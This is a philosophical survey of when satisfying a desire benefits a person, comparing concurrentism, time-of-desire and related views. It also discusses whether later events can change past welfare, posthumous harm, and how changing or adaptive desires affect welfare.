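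In the other case, Gary loves Japanese culture at twenty-one and wants to live in Japan, so he joins a Japanese company hoping it will send him there. By his late twenties he has lost interest completely, though he isn't averse to going. When he is thirty, the company sends him to Japan for two years, and the move doesn't interfere with anything else he wants.

Choo thinks that living in Japan does not in itself benefit Gary. The time-of-object and later-time views imply that it benefits him at thirty, when he no longer cares about living there. The time-of-desire view implies that it benefits him at twenty-one, nine years before he gets what he wanted. Fusion implies that he benefits at the two periods taken together. Choo agrees with concurrentism that Gary doesn't benefit, but disagrees with its implication that Helen doesn't either. Only his own view fits his judgments about both cases.

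He acknowledges that not everyone shares these judgments, and that philosophers who report one of them have usually considered only one kind of case. Considering the cases together might change people's minds. Someone who is sure that Gary doesn't benefit from a desire he has lost may start to wonder why Helen should benefit from an event that is over.

### Desires that depend on lasting

A defender of the time-of-desire view can reply that Gary wanted to live in Japan only if he still wanted to when the time came. A desire like this is conditional on its own persistence. At thirty, Gary no longer wants to live there, so the condition fails and his earlier desire isn't satisfied. On this reply, none of the six views implies that he benefits.

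Choo answers that some desires about the future are unconditional. For example, he wants to take care of his wife when he is old, whether or not he will want to then. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Time*, Sarch (2013) cites a similar observation by Krister Bykvist, that preferences expressing a person's ideals don't seem to be conditional on the person continuing to have them. So we can suppose that Gary's desire was unconditional too, and Choo thinks Gary still doesn't benefit.

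But it is hard to imagine a young man who wants to live in Japan at thirty even if the idea will bore him by then. Unconditional desires are easier to imagine when they resemble Choo's wish to take care of his wife, but Choo's view is less convincing in such cases. If he loses this desire in old age and takes care of her out of habit, we might hesitate to say that this doesn't benefit the man who once wanted it so much, although how good it is for his wife may influence our judgment.

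Choo adds that if all future-directed desires were conditional on lasting, nobody could benefit from a desire she had lost, which is what his view implies. He counts this in his favor, but it doesn't seem to favor his view over the time-of-desire and later-time views. If lost desires are never satisfied, those views also imply that nobody benefits from them. They would then agree with his view about both Helen and Gary, and the time-of-desire view is simpler.

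### Wanting it, and having got it

Because people's judgments about the cases differ, Choo also appeals to two principles. One is Dorsey's synchronic resonance constraint, on which a person benefits at a time only if she has the relevant desire at that time. It extends the ordinary resonance constraint, on which nothing can be good for someone who doesn't care about it. If that is right, it seems odd to say that something benefits her in a year when she doesn't care about it. The synchronic constraint rules out the time-of-object and later-time views, because both imply that Gary benefits at thirty, when he lacks the relevant desire.

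Richard Chappell (2013), in *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking for whose sake a future event is desirable. If Gary's living in Japan is desirable for his sake, it is presumably for the sake of Gary at twenty-one, who wants it, not Gary at thirty. Chappell isn't convinced that benefits must occur at a particular time, but thinks that if they do, it makes most sense to place them at the time of the desire. In a comment on Chappell's post, Dorsey agrees that this argument counts against the time-of-object view but notes that a concurrentist could accept it too.

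Lin questions whether desire theorists have to accept Dorsey's synchronic constraint. He compares it with the principle that an event can't benefit someone unless she wants it while it is happening. That principle would immediately establish concurrentism, so defenders of the time-of-desire view reject it, even though they accept the ordinary resonance constraint. Lin thinks other desire theorists can reject the synchronic constraint in the same way. Choo replies that the ordinary constraint supports the synchronic constraint but not the other principle, because it is meant to rule out benefits that mean nothing to the people who receive them. At twenty-one, Gary cares about living in Japan even though it is years away, so a benefit at that age wouldn't alienate him, whereas a benefit at thirty would.

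The other principle, Lin's, is that nobody receives a benefit until every necessary condition for receiving it has been met. Forcehimes (2019), in *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits*, gives the example of a baby who will eventually have a child but is not yet a parent. For a desire theorist, a benefit requires both a desire and its object. Helen therefore can't benefit in her youth, before she wants to have sung well, and Gary can't benefit at twenty-one, before he lives in Japan.

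Lin also supports these conclusions with an argument about chance. If someone is receiving a benefit now, he says, there is no chance now that any of its necessary conditions will not be met. But if the future is open, then when Gary was twenty-one there was still a chance that he would never go to Japan.

Dorsey objects that Lin's principle would force us to place Gary's benefit at thirty, when he no longer has the desire. But as Choo points out, the principle tells us only when people can't benefit. It doesn't imply that Gary benefits as soon as every condition has come about. Choo assesses the six views as follows:

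| | Every condition has always come about when she benefits | She can benefit before every condition has come about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **She always has the desire when she benefits** | Concurrentism; no-future time of desire | Time of desire |
| **She can benefit without having the desire then** | Later time; fusion | Time of object |

Purves would say that fusion, like concurrentism, satisfies both principles, because the desire and its object both occur within the combined time. Choo replies that someone who enjoyed only the first half of a soccer match didn't enjoy herself at the time made up of both halves. Similarly, Gary has the desire in only one part of the combined time.

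Some defenders of the time-of-desire view also dispute the table. In *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* (2013), Donald Bruckner argues that satisfying a desire someone no longer has can improve her past well-being. He begins by observing that many desires take time to satisfy, and that our well-being is affected during that time. According to Choo, Bruckner also thinks that facts about the future can satisfy a present desire. Suppose that in 2025 Eve wants to be pregnant in 2026, and she will be. It is already true in 2025 that she will be pregnant the next year, so perhaps every condition for her benefit is already met. Bruckner compares this to a shooting, which counts as a killing if the victim later dies of the wound.

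Choo replies that Eve's desire doesn't seem to be satisfied in 2025, because she hasn't yet got what she wants. He adds that if Eve can benefit before the pregnancy happens, she should also be able to benefit before she has the desire. She would then have benefited in 1999, when it was already true that she would want to be pregnant and that she would be. He says that anyone who treats the desire and the pregnancy differently needs to explain why.

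The synchronic resonance constraint, which Choo accepts, seems to provide a relevant difference between 1999 and 2025. Eve couldn't benefit in 1999 because she didn't have the desire then, but she does have it in 2025. Choo's first reply is stronger. Even if a shooting was already a killing when it happened, the victim was not yet dead. Similarly, Eve's desire in 2025 may be one that will be satisfied but isn't yet.

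The two principles leave no time at which Gary could benefit. Choo also rejects the suggestion that Gary benefits without benefiting at any time, partly because he thinks Gary gets no benefit of any kind. He also finds it odd that a benefit should have no time when the desire and its object both do. A critic could call Choo's own view odd too, since it lets people benefit from desires about the past but not from desires about the future that they have lost. Choo replies that the principles explain this difference, because by the time every condition has come about, Helen has the desire and Gary has lost it.

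### Whether the desire and its object must coincide

Concurrentism also satisfies both principles, so Choo needs a further reason to prefer his own view. Both views allow that people can benefit when their ordinary hopes for the future are fulfilled. If Gary had still wanted to live in Japan at thirty, both would imply that he benefited while he lived there and wanted to. But the views differ on Helen, whose desire began long after the singing had ended.

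Choo thinks Helen's case counts against concurrentism. He also argues that if distance in space doesn't prevent an event from benefiting or harming someone, distance in time shouldn't either. Suppose a man in Singapore wants his wife, an astronaut on the moon, not to cheat on him there. Desire theorists agree that it is bad for him if she does, even though she is far away.

Bradley once accepted an argument like this but later gave it up. He points out that we have a notion of how well someone is doing at a time, but not of how well she is doing at a place. Choo replies that when someone benefits is a separate question from whether she can benefit from something at a different time. This is true, but it doesn't fully restore the comparison between time and place, because a desire theorist who wants to know how good Helen's fifty-first year was has to decide which facts count toward that year,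 and she never has to do the same for a place.

Some critics of concurrentism add that it leaves out too many desires, since many of our desires are about the past or future. Choo rejects this objection, which would also apply to the no-future view. He says that if a drug made everyone care less about the present, we would have fewer desires about it, but satisfying them would benefit us just as before.

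Sarch defends a view he calls weak concurrentism but rejects strong concurrentism, on which only desires about the present count. He uses Phil Bricker's example of a man who achieves all the goals of his youth but looks back on them in old age with disgust. Sarch thinks a desire theorist should say that this regret makes the man's life worse, even though what he regrets is long past. Like Choo, Sarch thinks desires about the past can affect welfare. He concludes only that weak concurrentism is the best answer for someone who already thinks welfare consists in satisfying actual desires.

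In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester argues for concurrentism partly from the size of benefits. If a desire is satisfied and its strength at time *t* is *s*(*t*), he says, the benefit at *t* is

*b*(*t*) = *s*(*t*)

The idea is that something should benefit us only as much as we care about it at the time. When Gary lives in Japan, the strength of his desire is 0, so the benefit must be 0. This rules out the time-of-object and later-time views, but not the time-of-desire view. And if we apply the formula to every time, it conflicts with concurrentism. Suppose Ann wants a film with strength 5 for ten years, and it comes out in the tenth. According to the formula, she receives a benefit of 5 in the first year, but according to concurrentism, she doesn't benefit until the film exists. Forrester has to restrict the formula to times when the desire's object obtains, and a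 defender of the time-of-desire view will ask him to justify that restriction.

Forrester also thinks concurrentism has the advantage of ruling out benefits after death without a special clause, assuming that the dead have no desires. Lin has to add such a clause to the later-time view, requiring that a person exist when she benefits.

Forrester's main argument against the time-of-desire view is a case in which someone always wants the opposite of what she has. A woman lives in a crowded house until she is forty, longing to be alone. Then everyone moves out, and she starts longing for company. The time-of-desire view seems to imply that she benefits before forty from her later solitude, and after forty from the company she used to have. He thinks she never benefits, because "Well-being is about getting what you want when you want it."

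A defender of the time-of-desire view can reply that before forty the woman wanted to be alone *then*, and she wasn't. Forrester accepts that this avoids the problem, but he thinks it turns the time-of-desire view into concurrentism. If a desire's object includes a date, that object is the case either at all times or at none. So whenever a dated desire is satisfied, the person has the desire while its object is the case.

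This makes concurrentism more plausible in Helen's case. Her desire concerns particular past evenings, and at fifty it is still true that she sang well on them. A concurrentist who accepts dated objects can therefore say that Helen benefits at fifty. (Forrester also requires awareness, so he would say this only if she found out, perhaps from an old recording.) Gary could similarly benefit at twenty-one if it was already true that he would live in Japan at thirty. But a concurrentist who thinks the future is open can deny that this was already true, and would then agree with Choo about both Helen and Gary.

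Choo could object that we often want the event itself rather than the truth of a claim about it. He makes this point about the future, where it seems right. Eve wants to be pregnant, not just for it to be true in 2025 that she will be. It is less clear that the distinction matters for the past. Helen knows that the evenings are over and can't want them to happen now, so perhaps she can only want it to be true that she sang well.

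### How much a satisfied desire is worth

An answer to the timing question also affects how large a benefit is. Suppose someone has a desire of strength 5 for ten years, its object obtains for a single year, and the two periods never overlap. Suppose also that for each year in which she benefits, she gets a benefit equal to the strength of the desire. The totals are:

| View | The year comes before the desire | The year comes after the desire |
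| --- | --- | --- |
| Time of desire | 50 | 50 |
| Time of object | 5 | 5 |
| Later time | 50 | 5 |
| Concurrentism | 0 | 0 |
| No-future time of desire | 50 | 0 |

The table has no row for fusion because fusion doesn't assign the benefit to any of the separate years. If we reversed the lengths, so that a desire lasting one year had an object lasting ten, the time-of-desire view would give 5 and the time-of-object view would give 50.

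Forcehimes argues that the later-time view can't plausibly account for the size of benefits. He uses Lin's full version of the view, which also covers cases where the desire and its object overlap. On this version, a person starts to benefit once she has had the desire and its object has obtained, and she continues to benefit, while she lives, until both are over.

Suppose that on Monday you start wanting your country to have won more Olympic gold medals than any other. It takes the lead on Tuesday. You lose interest at the end of Wednesday, and another country overtakes yours at the end of Friday. Lin's view implies that you benefit from Tuesday to Friday, although you have the desire on only two of those days.

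If we fix the total benefit at 12 units and spread it evenly, you get 3 units a day. But if you had died at midnight on Wednesday, the same 12 units would fall on only two days, 6 on each. Your Tuesday would be twice as good for you because you were going to die on Wednesday, which Forcehimes finds hard to believe. This result also conflicts with Lin's argument from chance, because on Tuesday it was not yet settled how long you would live.

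The alternative is to count the full 12 units on each day, for a total of 48. Your death then doesn't change how good Tuesday was, but a very weak desire can produce an enormous benefit. Imagine a five-year-old who reads about space travel and forms a desire of strength 1 that we are not alone in the universe. Suppose there is life elsewhere, and she keeps the desire until she dies at seventy-five. At one unit a day, she gets more than 25,000 units. Forcehimes doesn't object to this total in itself, since the girl had the desire all that time. But if the girl had permanently lost interest the day after reading about space travel, the later-time view would still give her the same 25,000 units, because there would still be life elsewhere for the rest of her life.

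Defenders of the later-time view might say that the benefit shrinks once the desire is gone. They would then have to say how quickly it shrinks, and why a desire the person no longer has should still benefit her at all. If the benefit stopped as soon as the desire did, the girl would benefit only on days when she had the desire, and the view would lose its distinctive claim about Gary.

Forcehimes exempts the time-of-desire view from this objection because, on that view, the girl stops benefiting when she loses interest. But the view also implies that the length of a desire matters a great deal. Suppose two novelists each want a film of their book with strength 5, one for ten years and the other for one, and both lose interest before their films come out. The first gets 50 units of benefit and the second gets 5, though the films run for equally long. This may be acceptable, since we often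 think it matters more to fulfil a long-held ambition than a recent one. If it seems excessive, we could fix the total at 5 and give the first novelist half a unit a year. But then how much she benefited in the first year would depend on how many more years she kept wanting the film, much as your welfare on Tuesday depended on when you died.

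## Whether later events can change how well off someone was

On the time-of-desire view, Gary was better off at twenty-one because he would live in Japan at thirty. Someone who isn't a desire theorist can also think welfare depends on the future. King (2019), in *The good of today depends not on the good of tomorrow*, imagines a mathematician who works for years on a theorem and either proves it on the last day of his life or never does. If we think he was better off during those years in the life where he succeeds, we treat welfare as "future-sensitive", meaning that how well off a person is now can depend on what happens later.

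### A prize before a disgrace

Dorsey thinks welfare is future-sensitive, meaning that how well off someone is at a given time can depend on what happens later. O. J. Simpson won the Heisman Trophy, college football's best-known award. He was later tried for murder and acquitted, but his reputation never recovered. Dorsey says that a prize like this is worth more to the winner on the day itself if it is a stepping stone to later success than if it is a mere "teaser" before a downfall. Suppose it is worth 10 as a stepping stone and 6 as a teaser. Then Simpson's prize was worth only 6 to him on the day he won it, although nobody at the ceremony could have known.

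Velleman holds that how a person is faring at a moment is "a temporally local matter". Dorsey replies with the case of someone who wanders into a theatre full of athletes and happens to win the trophy. Winning might be good for him, but it would surely be better for a player who had trained for years. The example is persuasive, but it concerns the effect of earlier events. Someone can agree that years of training make the trophy worth more and still deny that a later disgrace reduces its worth.

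Dorsey also accepts a stronger claim, that a later event can itself make someone better off at an earlier time. On the weaker claim, the prize is good for Simpson on the day, and later events only help determine how good it is. Gary's case needs the stronger claim, because at twenty-one he had only the desire. Both claims imply that a person's welfare on a given day would have been different if later events had been different.

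We could instead say that the day was as good as it seemed but contributed less to the person's life. King (2018), in *Pulling Apart Well-Being at a Time and the Goodness of a Life*, describes Wade, who helps a stranded motorist change a tyre and drives away happy. Years later, Wade learns that a neighbour has abused Wade's son. Neither man ever realizes that the neighbour was the motorist. King thinks that Wade was better off that afternoon than if he had driven past, but that his life as a whole may be worse because he stopped. If so, an increase in someone's welfare can make his life worse even when nothing else in it changes.

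Dorsey could avoid this surprising result by saying that Wade's afternoon was not so good after all. He admits that the choice matters little, since we can rank whole lives the same way whether the later event lowers the value of the day or only the day's contribution to the life. That leaves our judgments about the day itself, and most people would probably say that Wade had a good afternoon and that Simpson was doing very well when he won.

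### Knowing and measuring how someone is doing

If welfare depends on the future, nobody can be sure how well she is doing now, because some of what determines it hasn't happened yet. In his 2018 paper, King counts this against future-sensitivity. He says that "We'll see in a few months" is not an appropriate answer to "How are you?", whereas a person who is asked whether she made the right choice can sensibly say that she should know by tomorrow. In 2019 he is more cautious, allowing that we might talk about welfare as we talk about investments, whose quality depends on how they turn out, and that a person's report of how she is doing could be an estimate.

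Anyone who thinks Bea is worse off than Ann already accepts that people can be wrong about how well they are doing. But the forger knows who wrote the letters and could correct Bea's mistake today. If Bea's welfare today depended on events ten years from now, even someone who knew everything about the present might be unable to tell her how well she was doing.

Choo notes that Douglas Portmore has also argued that dependence on the future leads to counterintuitive results. Portmore thinks a plausible desire theory would count only desires that are independent of the future. He also thinks that an achievement makes an earlier sacrifice less harmful. These views, which may seem to conflict, are compatible if the achievement reduces the harm to the person's life as a whole without changing her welfare during the sacrifice.

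King finds a more serious problem in the way researchers measure welfare. In a typical trial, they randomly assign people to two groups, survey everyone, offer a programme to one group, and survey everyone again. If both groups score 5 at first, and later the programme group scores 7 while the other still scores 5, the researchers conclude that the programme raised welfare by 2. But if welfare is future-sensitive, the programme may also have made the participants better off before it began, and the first survey could not have detected this. Governments might then have to consider policies for improving people's pasts.

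King acknowledges that a defender of future-sensitivity could ask researchers to revise their methods, or say that they are measuring something other than welfare. The second reply is hard to dismiss, because Ann and Bea would fill in any survey identically, and a philosopher who thinks Bea is worse off must already accept that surveys miss part of welfare.

### Levels that depend on one another

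King's main conclusion is a constraint: a person's welfare can't depend both on the future and on itself. Welfare that depends on itself sounds absurd, but he shows that it need not be. Suppose Dries used to be at level 5 and would now be at 7, except that he also gets a bonus worth 20 percent of his improvement. An improvement of 2 gives a bonus of 0.4, which raises him to 7.4. But then he has improved by 2.4, so the bonus should be 0.48, and so on. If *w* is his present level, then

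*w* = 7 + 0.2(*w* − 5)

and *w* = 7.5. A larger bonus can cause trouble. If it were worth 100 percent of the improvement, the equation would become *w* = *w* + 2, which has no solution.

King thinks the real difficulty arises when earlier levels of welfare also depend on later ones. Dries's level on Monday might then depend on his level on Tuesday, which might depend on his level on Monday and on every other day of his life. King calls this "a problem of too many moving parts". We wanted to assess each moment so that we could ask how the moments together make up a life, but now we can't assess any moment without assessing all the others. He also doubts that equations with so many unknowns would have a single solution.

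This doubt seems too pessimistic. Suppose both of Dries's levels get the bonus. If *e* is his earlier level, then

*e* = 5 + 0.2(*w* − *e*)
*w* = 7 + 0.2(*w* − *e*)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *w* − *e* = 2, so *e* = 5.4 and *w* = 7.4. Equations like these have exactly one solution, however many moments there are, as long as the combined influence of all the levels on each level is small enough. This does not answer King's other complaint that a number we can find only by considering the whole life hardly describes how Dries was doing on Monday.

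Dorsey can also reply that the value of the prize depends on later events, such as a trial, rather than on later levels of welfare, so the account need not be circular. King thinks similar complications would arise on Dorsey's view, but he doesn't work them out. Desire theorists are more likely to face this problem because people have desires about welfare itself. For example, someone may want to be better off next year than she is now, or want her husband to do well while he wants the same for her.

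### The mother of a president

In *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, Bruckner defends his view against the charge of backward causation, the objection that a later event could make someone's past better or worse only by causing a change in it. An ordinary example shows how he can answer it. Suppose a woman gives birth in 1950 and her son becomes president in 2000. We can then say that the woman in the maternity ward was the mother of a future president, even though the election didn't cause anything to happen in 1950.

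The example shows that some properties depend on the future without backward causation, but it leaves open whether welfare is one of them. If a goal is scored in the tenth minute of a football match, the rest of the match determines whether it was the winning goal, but not whether it was well struck. In Dorsey's view, having a good day can be like scoring the winning goal, while in King's it is more like striking the ball well.

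The answer may differ from one good to another. Ann's toothache on a Tuesday is bad for her then, whatever happens later. But writing a chapter that day might count as an achievement only if she eventually finishes the novel. Even then, a list theorist might say the achievement benefits her only when she finishes it, in which case her welfare on Tuesday wouldn't depend on the future.

### The burnt manuscript

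Suppose that in the last year of her life Ann wants above all for her final novel to be published as she wrote it. She dies believing that it will be. Two years later, her publisher burns the only manuscript. Was this bad for Ann?

*Posthumous harm and changing desires* explains the usual defence of the claim that the fire made Ann worse off, which is that an event harms someone if she wants something to be true and the event makes it false. The fire did this to what Ann wanted. But the ancient philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't harm us, because it hasn't come while we exist, and once it comes we no longer exist. By the same reasoning, the fire couldn't make Ann worse off, because she no longer existed when her manuscript burned.

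George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg replied that the person harmed is the living Ann. Franchitti explains in *I Owe It to Her* that Pitcher distinguishes the person as she was when alive from the person as she is in death. The fire can't cause the living Ann any pain, but it can thwart an interest she had. On this account, she was already worse off in her last year, because it was true then that her novel would never appear, though nobody could have known it. Like the election in the president's case, the fire makes a difference to what was true earlier without causing anything to happen earlier.

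Feinberg also appealed to a case in which a living person is harmed by events he knows nothing about. *Posthumous Repugnancy* points out that such events might harm him only through effects he feels. For example, people might stop inviting him because of a slander he never hears about. The case of Ann and Bea excludes such effects, but Bea is alive while she lacks readers. To apply the conclusion about her to the burnt manuscript, we have to suppose that an event can be bad for someone even if it happens after she dies.

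Levenbook (2013), in *Welfare and Harm After Death*, shows that the case against posthumous harm depends on the premise that nothing that happens after a person's death can lower that person's welfare. She accepts that an event harms someone only if it lowers their welfare compared with some benchmark, and that nobody exists after death. But without the additional premise, it doesn't follow that the fire was harmless to Ann. Pitcher and Feinberg deny that premise, so a sceptic about posthumous harm needs to argue for it.

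James Stacey Taylor holds that events after our deaths can't affect us and therefore can't harm us. Chappell's point about the two senses of "affect" applies here too. Pitcher and Feinberg never said that the fire alters Ann, and the dispute is over whether she has self-interested reasons to care about it.

Sceptics have a more persuasive objection to the claim that Ann was worse off during her last year. In *Whole-Life Welfarism*, Bramble (2014) discusses the similar view that death harms us while we are alive by frustrating our desires. Like Velleman, he thinks later success doesn't make a deprived youth any better, and he adds that nobody would try to harm an enemy by frustrating desires the enemy had lost. This second point has less force against Pitcher and Feinberg, since Ann never lost her desire. People have also taken revenge on dead enemies. Royalists had Oliver Cromwell's body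 dug up and hanged in 1661, though perhaps mainly to impress the living.

Joyce Jenkins tried to spare desire theorists this choice by suggesting that a posthumous event can't itself harm a person, but can reveal that something else had already harmed her. Ekendahl and Johansson reply in *Dead and Gone?* that this amounts to the view Jenkins wanted to avoid. The example of Ann's manuscript suggests why. If Ann was worse off in her last year only because of the later fire, her welfare depended on a posthumous event. If she was worse off because her publisher was already planning the fire, she would have been just as badly off had the publisher relented after her funeral and published the novel, even though she would then have got what she wanted.

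A desire theorist can avoid these problems by giving up the claim that the harm occurred at a particular time. As Bramble points out, something might make a life worse without making the person worse off at any time. If a life is better the more of the person's desires are satisfied, the fire made Ann's life worse, but she needn't have had a worse year than she seemed to. King's arguments wouldn't apply, since they are about how well off a person is at a time. But a desire theorist would still have to explain why Ann's wish for her novel counts when Sheila's hope for the squirrel does not. Portmore argues that nobody has found a plausible way to exclude desires like Sheila's while including desires for fame after death.

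### What death takes away

Whether the fire was bad for Ann is a different question from whether her death was. Suppose she died at fifty but would otherwise have lived to eighty, and that each year was or would have been worth 8 to her. Her life was worth 400 and could have been worth 640, so she lost 240 by dying. On this account, death is bad for her because it deprives her of further life, not in itself.

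| View | The manuscript burns after Ann's death | Ann dies at fifty instead of eighty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Subject-internalism** | Not bad for her | Can be bad for her |
| **Concurrentism** | Not bad for her | Can be bad for her |
| **Time of desire** | Bad for her while she had the desire | Can be bad for her |

Subject-internalists can accept this account because thirty more years would have contained more of the inner states they think are good. But they must deny that the fire was bad for Ann, since it made no difference to her body or mind while she was alive. Concurrentists usually agree about the fire because Ann no longer had the desire when the manuscript burned. If the object of her desire includes a date, and the future was already settled, they could instead say that she was worse off while she was alive. The time-of-desire view implies that she was worse off in her last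 year, as Pitcher and Feinberg thought.

Frustrated desires can't fully explain why death is bad. Bramble imagines Luna, who would have developed a deep love of poetry if she had lived. She had never wanted to read poetry, so dying didn't frustrate any such desire, yet missing out on that love seems to be part of what made her death bad.

Defenders of the deprivation account also have to answer Epicurus's question about when death is bad for someone. Bradley says that Ann is worse off during the years she would have enjoyed, because her welfare is then zero instead of 8. Bramble objects that the dead have no welfare level at all, just as a radio turned all the way down produces no sound rather than a sound of zero volume. He imagines Rip, who has a very good childhood and adulthood separated by a long period of unconsciousness. If Rip is at level 8 for forty years and unconscious for sixty,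 counting the unconscious years as zero gives him an average of 3.2, which seems far too low. Bradley could reply that averages are a poor measure of how good a life is, since Rip's total is 320 either way. And we can say that Ann's death deprived her of 240 units of welfare without assigning the dead a welfare level, by comparing the life she had with the longer one she would have had.

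## Agents whose desires and values change

In 1979, Richard Brandt argued against desire theories of welfare on the grounds that people's desires change. He imagined a six-year-old who wants to spend his fiftieth birthday riding a roller coaster, but who no longer wants to when he turns fifty. Few people would say the ride would be good for him at fifty because he wanted it at six. Brandt doubted that anyone could explain clearly what it would mean to satisfy a person's changing desires as fully as possible over a whole life. He thought a theory based on happiness avoided this problem.

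A desire theorist could count only the desires a person has at the time, as concurrentists do. She could also count all his desires equally, whenever he has them, or give past desires less weight the older they are or the less he resembles who he was when he had them.

Counting them equally can have strange results. Suppose the boy wants the ride with strength 5 every day from age six to twelve, or about 2,190 days, and the man is averse to it with strength 10, but only on the day of the ride. On the time-of-desire view, the ride adds 10,950 units to the boy's welfare and reduces the man's by 10. On the later-time view, only that day counts, so the old wish adds 5 and the aversion subtracts 10. Heathwood reports that desire theorists agree less about whether it matters how long a desire lasts than about whether its strength matters.

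Brandt's boy may not have had the kind of desire the example needs. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, considers someone who loves grapes and knows she will dislike them when she is old. If asked now, she might favour having grapes in old age, but probably only because she would enjoy some today. She doesn't really care whether her older self has them. Similarly, the boy probably likes roller coasters and can't imagine a birthday without one.

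Other past desires are harder to dismiss. Parfit discusses someone who for years wanted to be a poet, whatever he might want later, but has since lost the desire. It is hard to believe that he must now write poems for his own good. In *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, Dorsey (2011) describes someone who wants in 2010 to climb Everest in 2012, develops an aversion to the idea in 2011, and has to climb it anyway. Dorsey's time-of-desire view implies that the climb was good for him in 2010, when he wanted it.

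Parfit thinks it matters why a desire went away. Someone who gave up poetry because he came to think it worthless has a reason to ignore his earlier wish, but someone who simply lost interest has not rejected anything. The University of Oxford talk *Past Desires and Well-being* argues that desire theorists must give no weight to lost desires about the present, even those that weren't conditional on lasting. Preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, must also decide how to treat lost ones. Rønnow-Rasmussen argues in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* that each of the main positions open to them creates new problems.

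### Nora's farm

Throughout her thirties, Nora wants, with strength 8, to run her family's farm in her forties. She thinks of it as her life's work and wants to do it whether or not she still wants to by then. In her forties she wants, with strength 6, not to run it.

| View | She runs the farm in her forties | She doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time of desire | 80 − 60 = +20 | −80 + 60 = −20 |
| Later time | 80 − 60 = +20 | −80 + 60 = −20 |
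| Concurrentism | −60 | +60 |

Concurrentism implies that leaving is better for Nora by 120 units, while the other two views imply that staying is better for her by 40. Those two views agree here only because the early desire and the time on the farm each last ten years.

Giving her earlier desire less weight could change the result. If the weight is *d*, running the farm is worth 80*d* − 60, which is positive only when *d* is more than 0.75. If a desire loses 5 percent of its weight each year, its weight after ten years is about 0.6, and running the farm is worth 48 − 60 = −12. We could also make the weight depend on how much Nora has changed. Franklin-Hall observes in *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024) that past values could still matter even if they count for less as a person's psychological connection to her past self weakens. Similarly, Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing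 Selves* (2019) that people make decisions by combining the values of their past, present and future selves, each with its own weight.

But we have to measure the distance from a particular time. If we measure from Nora's forties, the earlier desire counts for less and she should leave. If we measure from her thirties, the later desire counts for less, running the farm is worth 80 − 36 = +44, and she should stay. This dependence on time may be acceptable in a theory of choice, because people choose at a particular time. It is less acceptable in a theory of welfare, since we wanted to know how good running the farm would be for Nora, and we now have two answers.

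### Letting each self judge its own life

Some choices determine what the chooser will want. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) imagines a philosopher who could teach at Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he leads. He also imagines someone who will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she doesn't.

He shows that two natural principles conflict in cases like these. One is that a life is good for someone if and only if she would favour it while leading it. The other is that if she would prefer one life to another whichever of them she led, the preferred life is better for her. In the table, positive numbers mean that she favours a life, negative numbers that she dislikes it, and zero that she is indifferent.

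| | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **If she leads life 1** | 0 | −2 |
| **If she leads life 2** | 8 | 6 |

She prefers life 1 in both rows, so the second principle implies that life 1 is better for her. But she would be indifferent to life 1 if she led it, and she would favour life 2 if she led that. The first principle therefore implies that only life 2 is good for her, and a life that isn't good can't be better than one that is.

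Bykvist rejects the second principle. He thinks we should compare only how she would feel about each life while leading it, so life 2 is better, by 6 to 0. Someone might object that in life 2 she would always wish she had chosen differently. Bykvist answers that any regret she felt would already affect her attitude to her life as a whole, so we shouldn't subtract it again.

In the 2007 paper, Bykvist assumes that each person's attitudes stay the same throughout life. He later applied the idea to attitudes that change during a life, and Moreno explains the options with an example from Thomas Nagel, in which you prefer adventure when you are young and quiet when you are old, and you get each when you want it. Suppose your young self values the adventurous youth at +10 and the quiet old age at −5, while your old self values them at −3 and +7.

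| What we count towards each period | Youth | Old age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Your attitudes during that period, to both periods | 10 − 5 = 5 | −3 + 7 = 4 |
| Your attitudes to that period, at both times | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 + 7 = 2 |
| Your attitude to that period while you live it | 10 | 7 |

Bykvist defends the method in the last row, which resembles concurrentism. He argues against the method in the first row with a case in which your young self values youth at −2 and old age at +2, and your old self values them at −4 and +4. You dislike your youth while you are young and like your old age while you are old, so your life seems to have improved, but the method in the first row gives zero for both periods.

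Moreno replies that the answer depends on whether you really care about the other period. If your young self cares that a better time is coming, she might say that hoping for it made life worth living. But that hope is part of what her youth was like, so Bykvist can say, as he did about regret, that it already affects how she feels about her youth. Moreno's more persuasive point is that "how well off were you then?" and "how good was that period for you?" may be different questions. The first two rows of the table answer one each. Bykvist allows that attitudes to other times may affect the value of a whole life, though not how well off someone is at any particular time.

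### Changing the desire instead of the world

Nora would tire of farming at forty if left to herself. Suppose her brothers need her to stay, so they spend years keeping her away from anyone who might suggest a different life. She still wants to run the farm throughout her forties, with strength 6. On concurrentism, she gets +60 for running it, the same as if she had come to want to leave and had left.

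Counting past desires makes the brothers' campaign look even better. On the time-of-desire view, Nora gets 80 + 60 = 140 units, compared with −20 if she had changed her mind and left. The desire to leave doesn't count against the campaign on either view, because the brothers prevented her from forming it.

Adaptive preferences are desires that people adjust to fit what they can get. Jon Elster's example was the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen worried that people in lasting poverty may seem satisfied because they have learned to want very little.

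Adapting often helps people. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching seems better off than one who spends thirty years longing to perform. A desire theorist can easily explain this, but also seems committed to saying that changing someone's desires can be just as good for her as giving her what she would otherwise have wanted.

His view has a related problem with people who stop wanting things. If Nora became too depressed to want anything, she would have no frustrated desires, and her score would rise from −60 to 0. *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) discusses the objection that desire theories imply that severe depression is harmless. Mariqueo-Russell replies in part that we have some basic standing desires about how we feel, and that a desire doesn't always motivate us in proportion to its strength. A depressed person might therefore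 still want very much to feel better while doing nothing about it.

We can also create new desires just to satisfy them, as in Parfit's example of the addictive drug. Heathwood answered that the addict isn't genuinely attracted to the dose. Bykvist suggests a different answer, using the example of a headache. You prefer not having a headache to having one. If this preference made not having one good for you, you could improve your life by acquiring more preferences like it. He thinks most of us are averse to having a headache but neutral about not having one, so its absence isn't good for us. The addict may likewise be averse to missing a dose but neutral about getting it.

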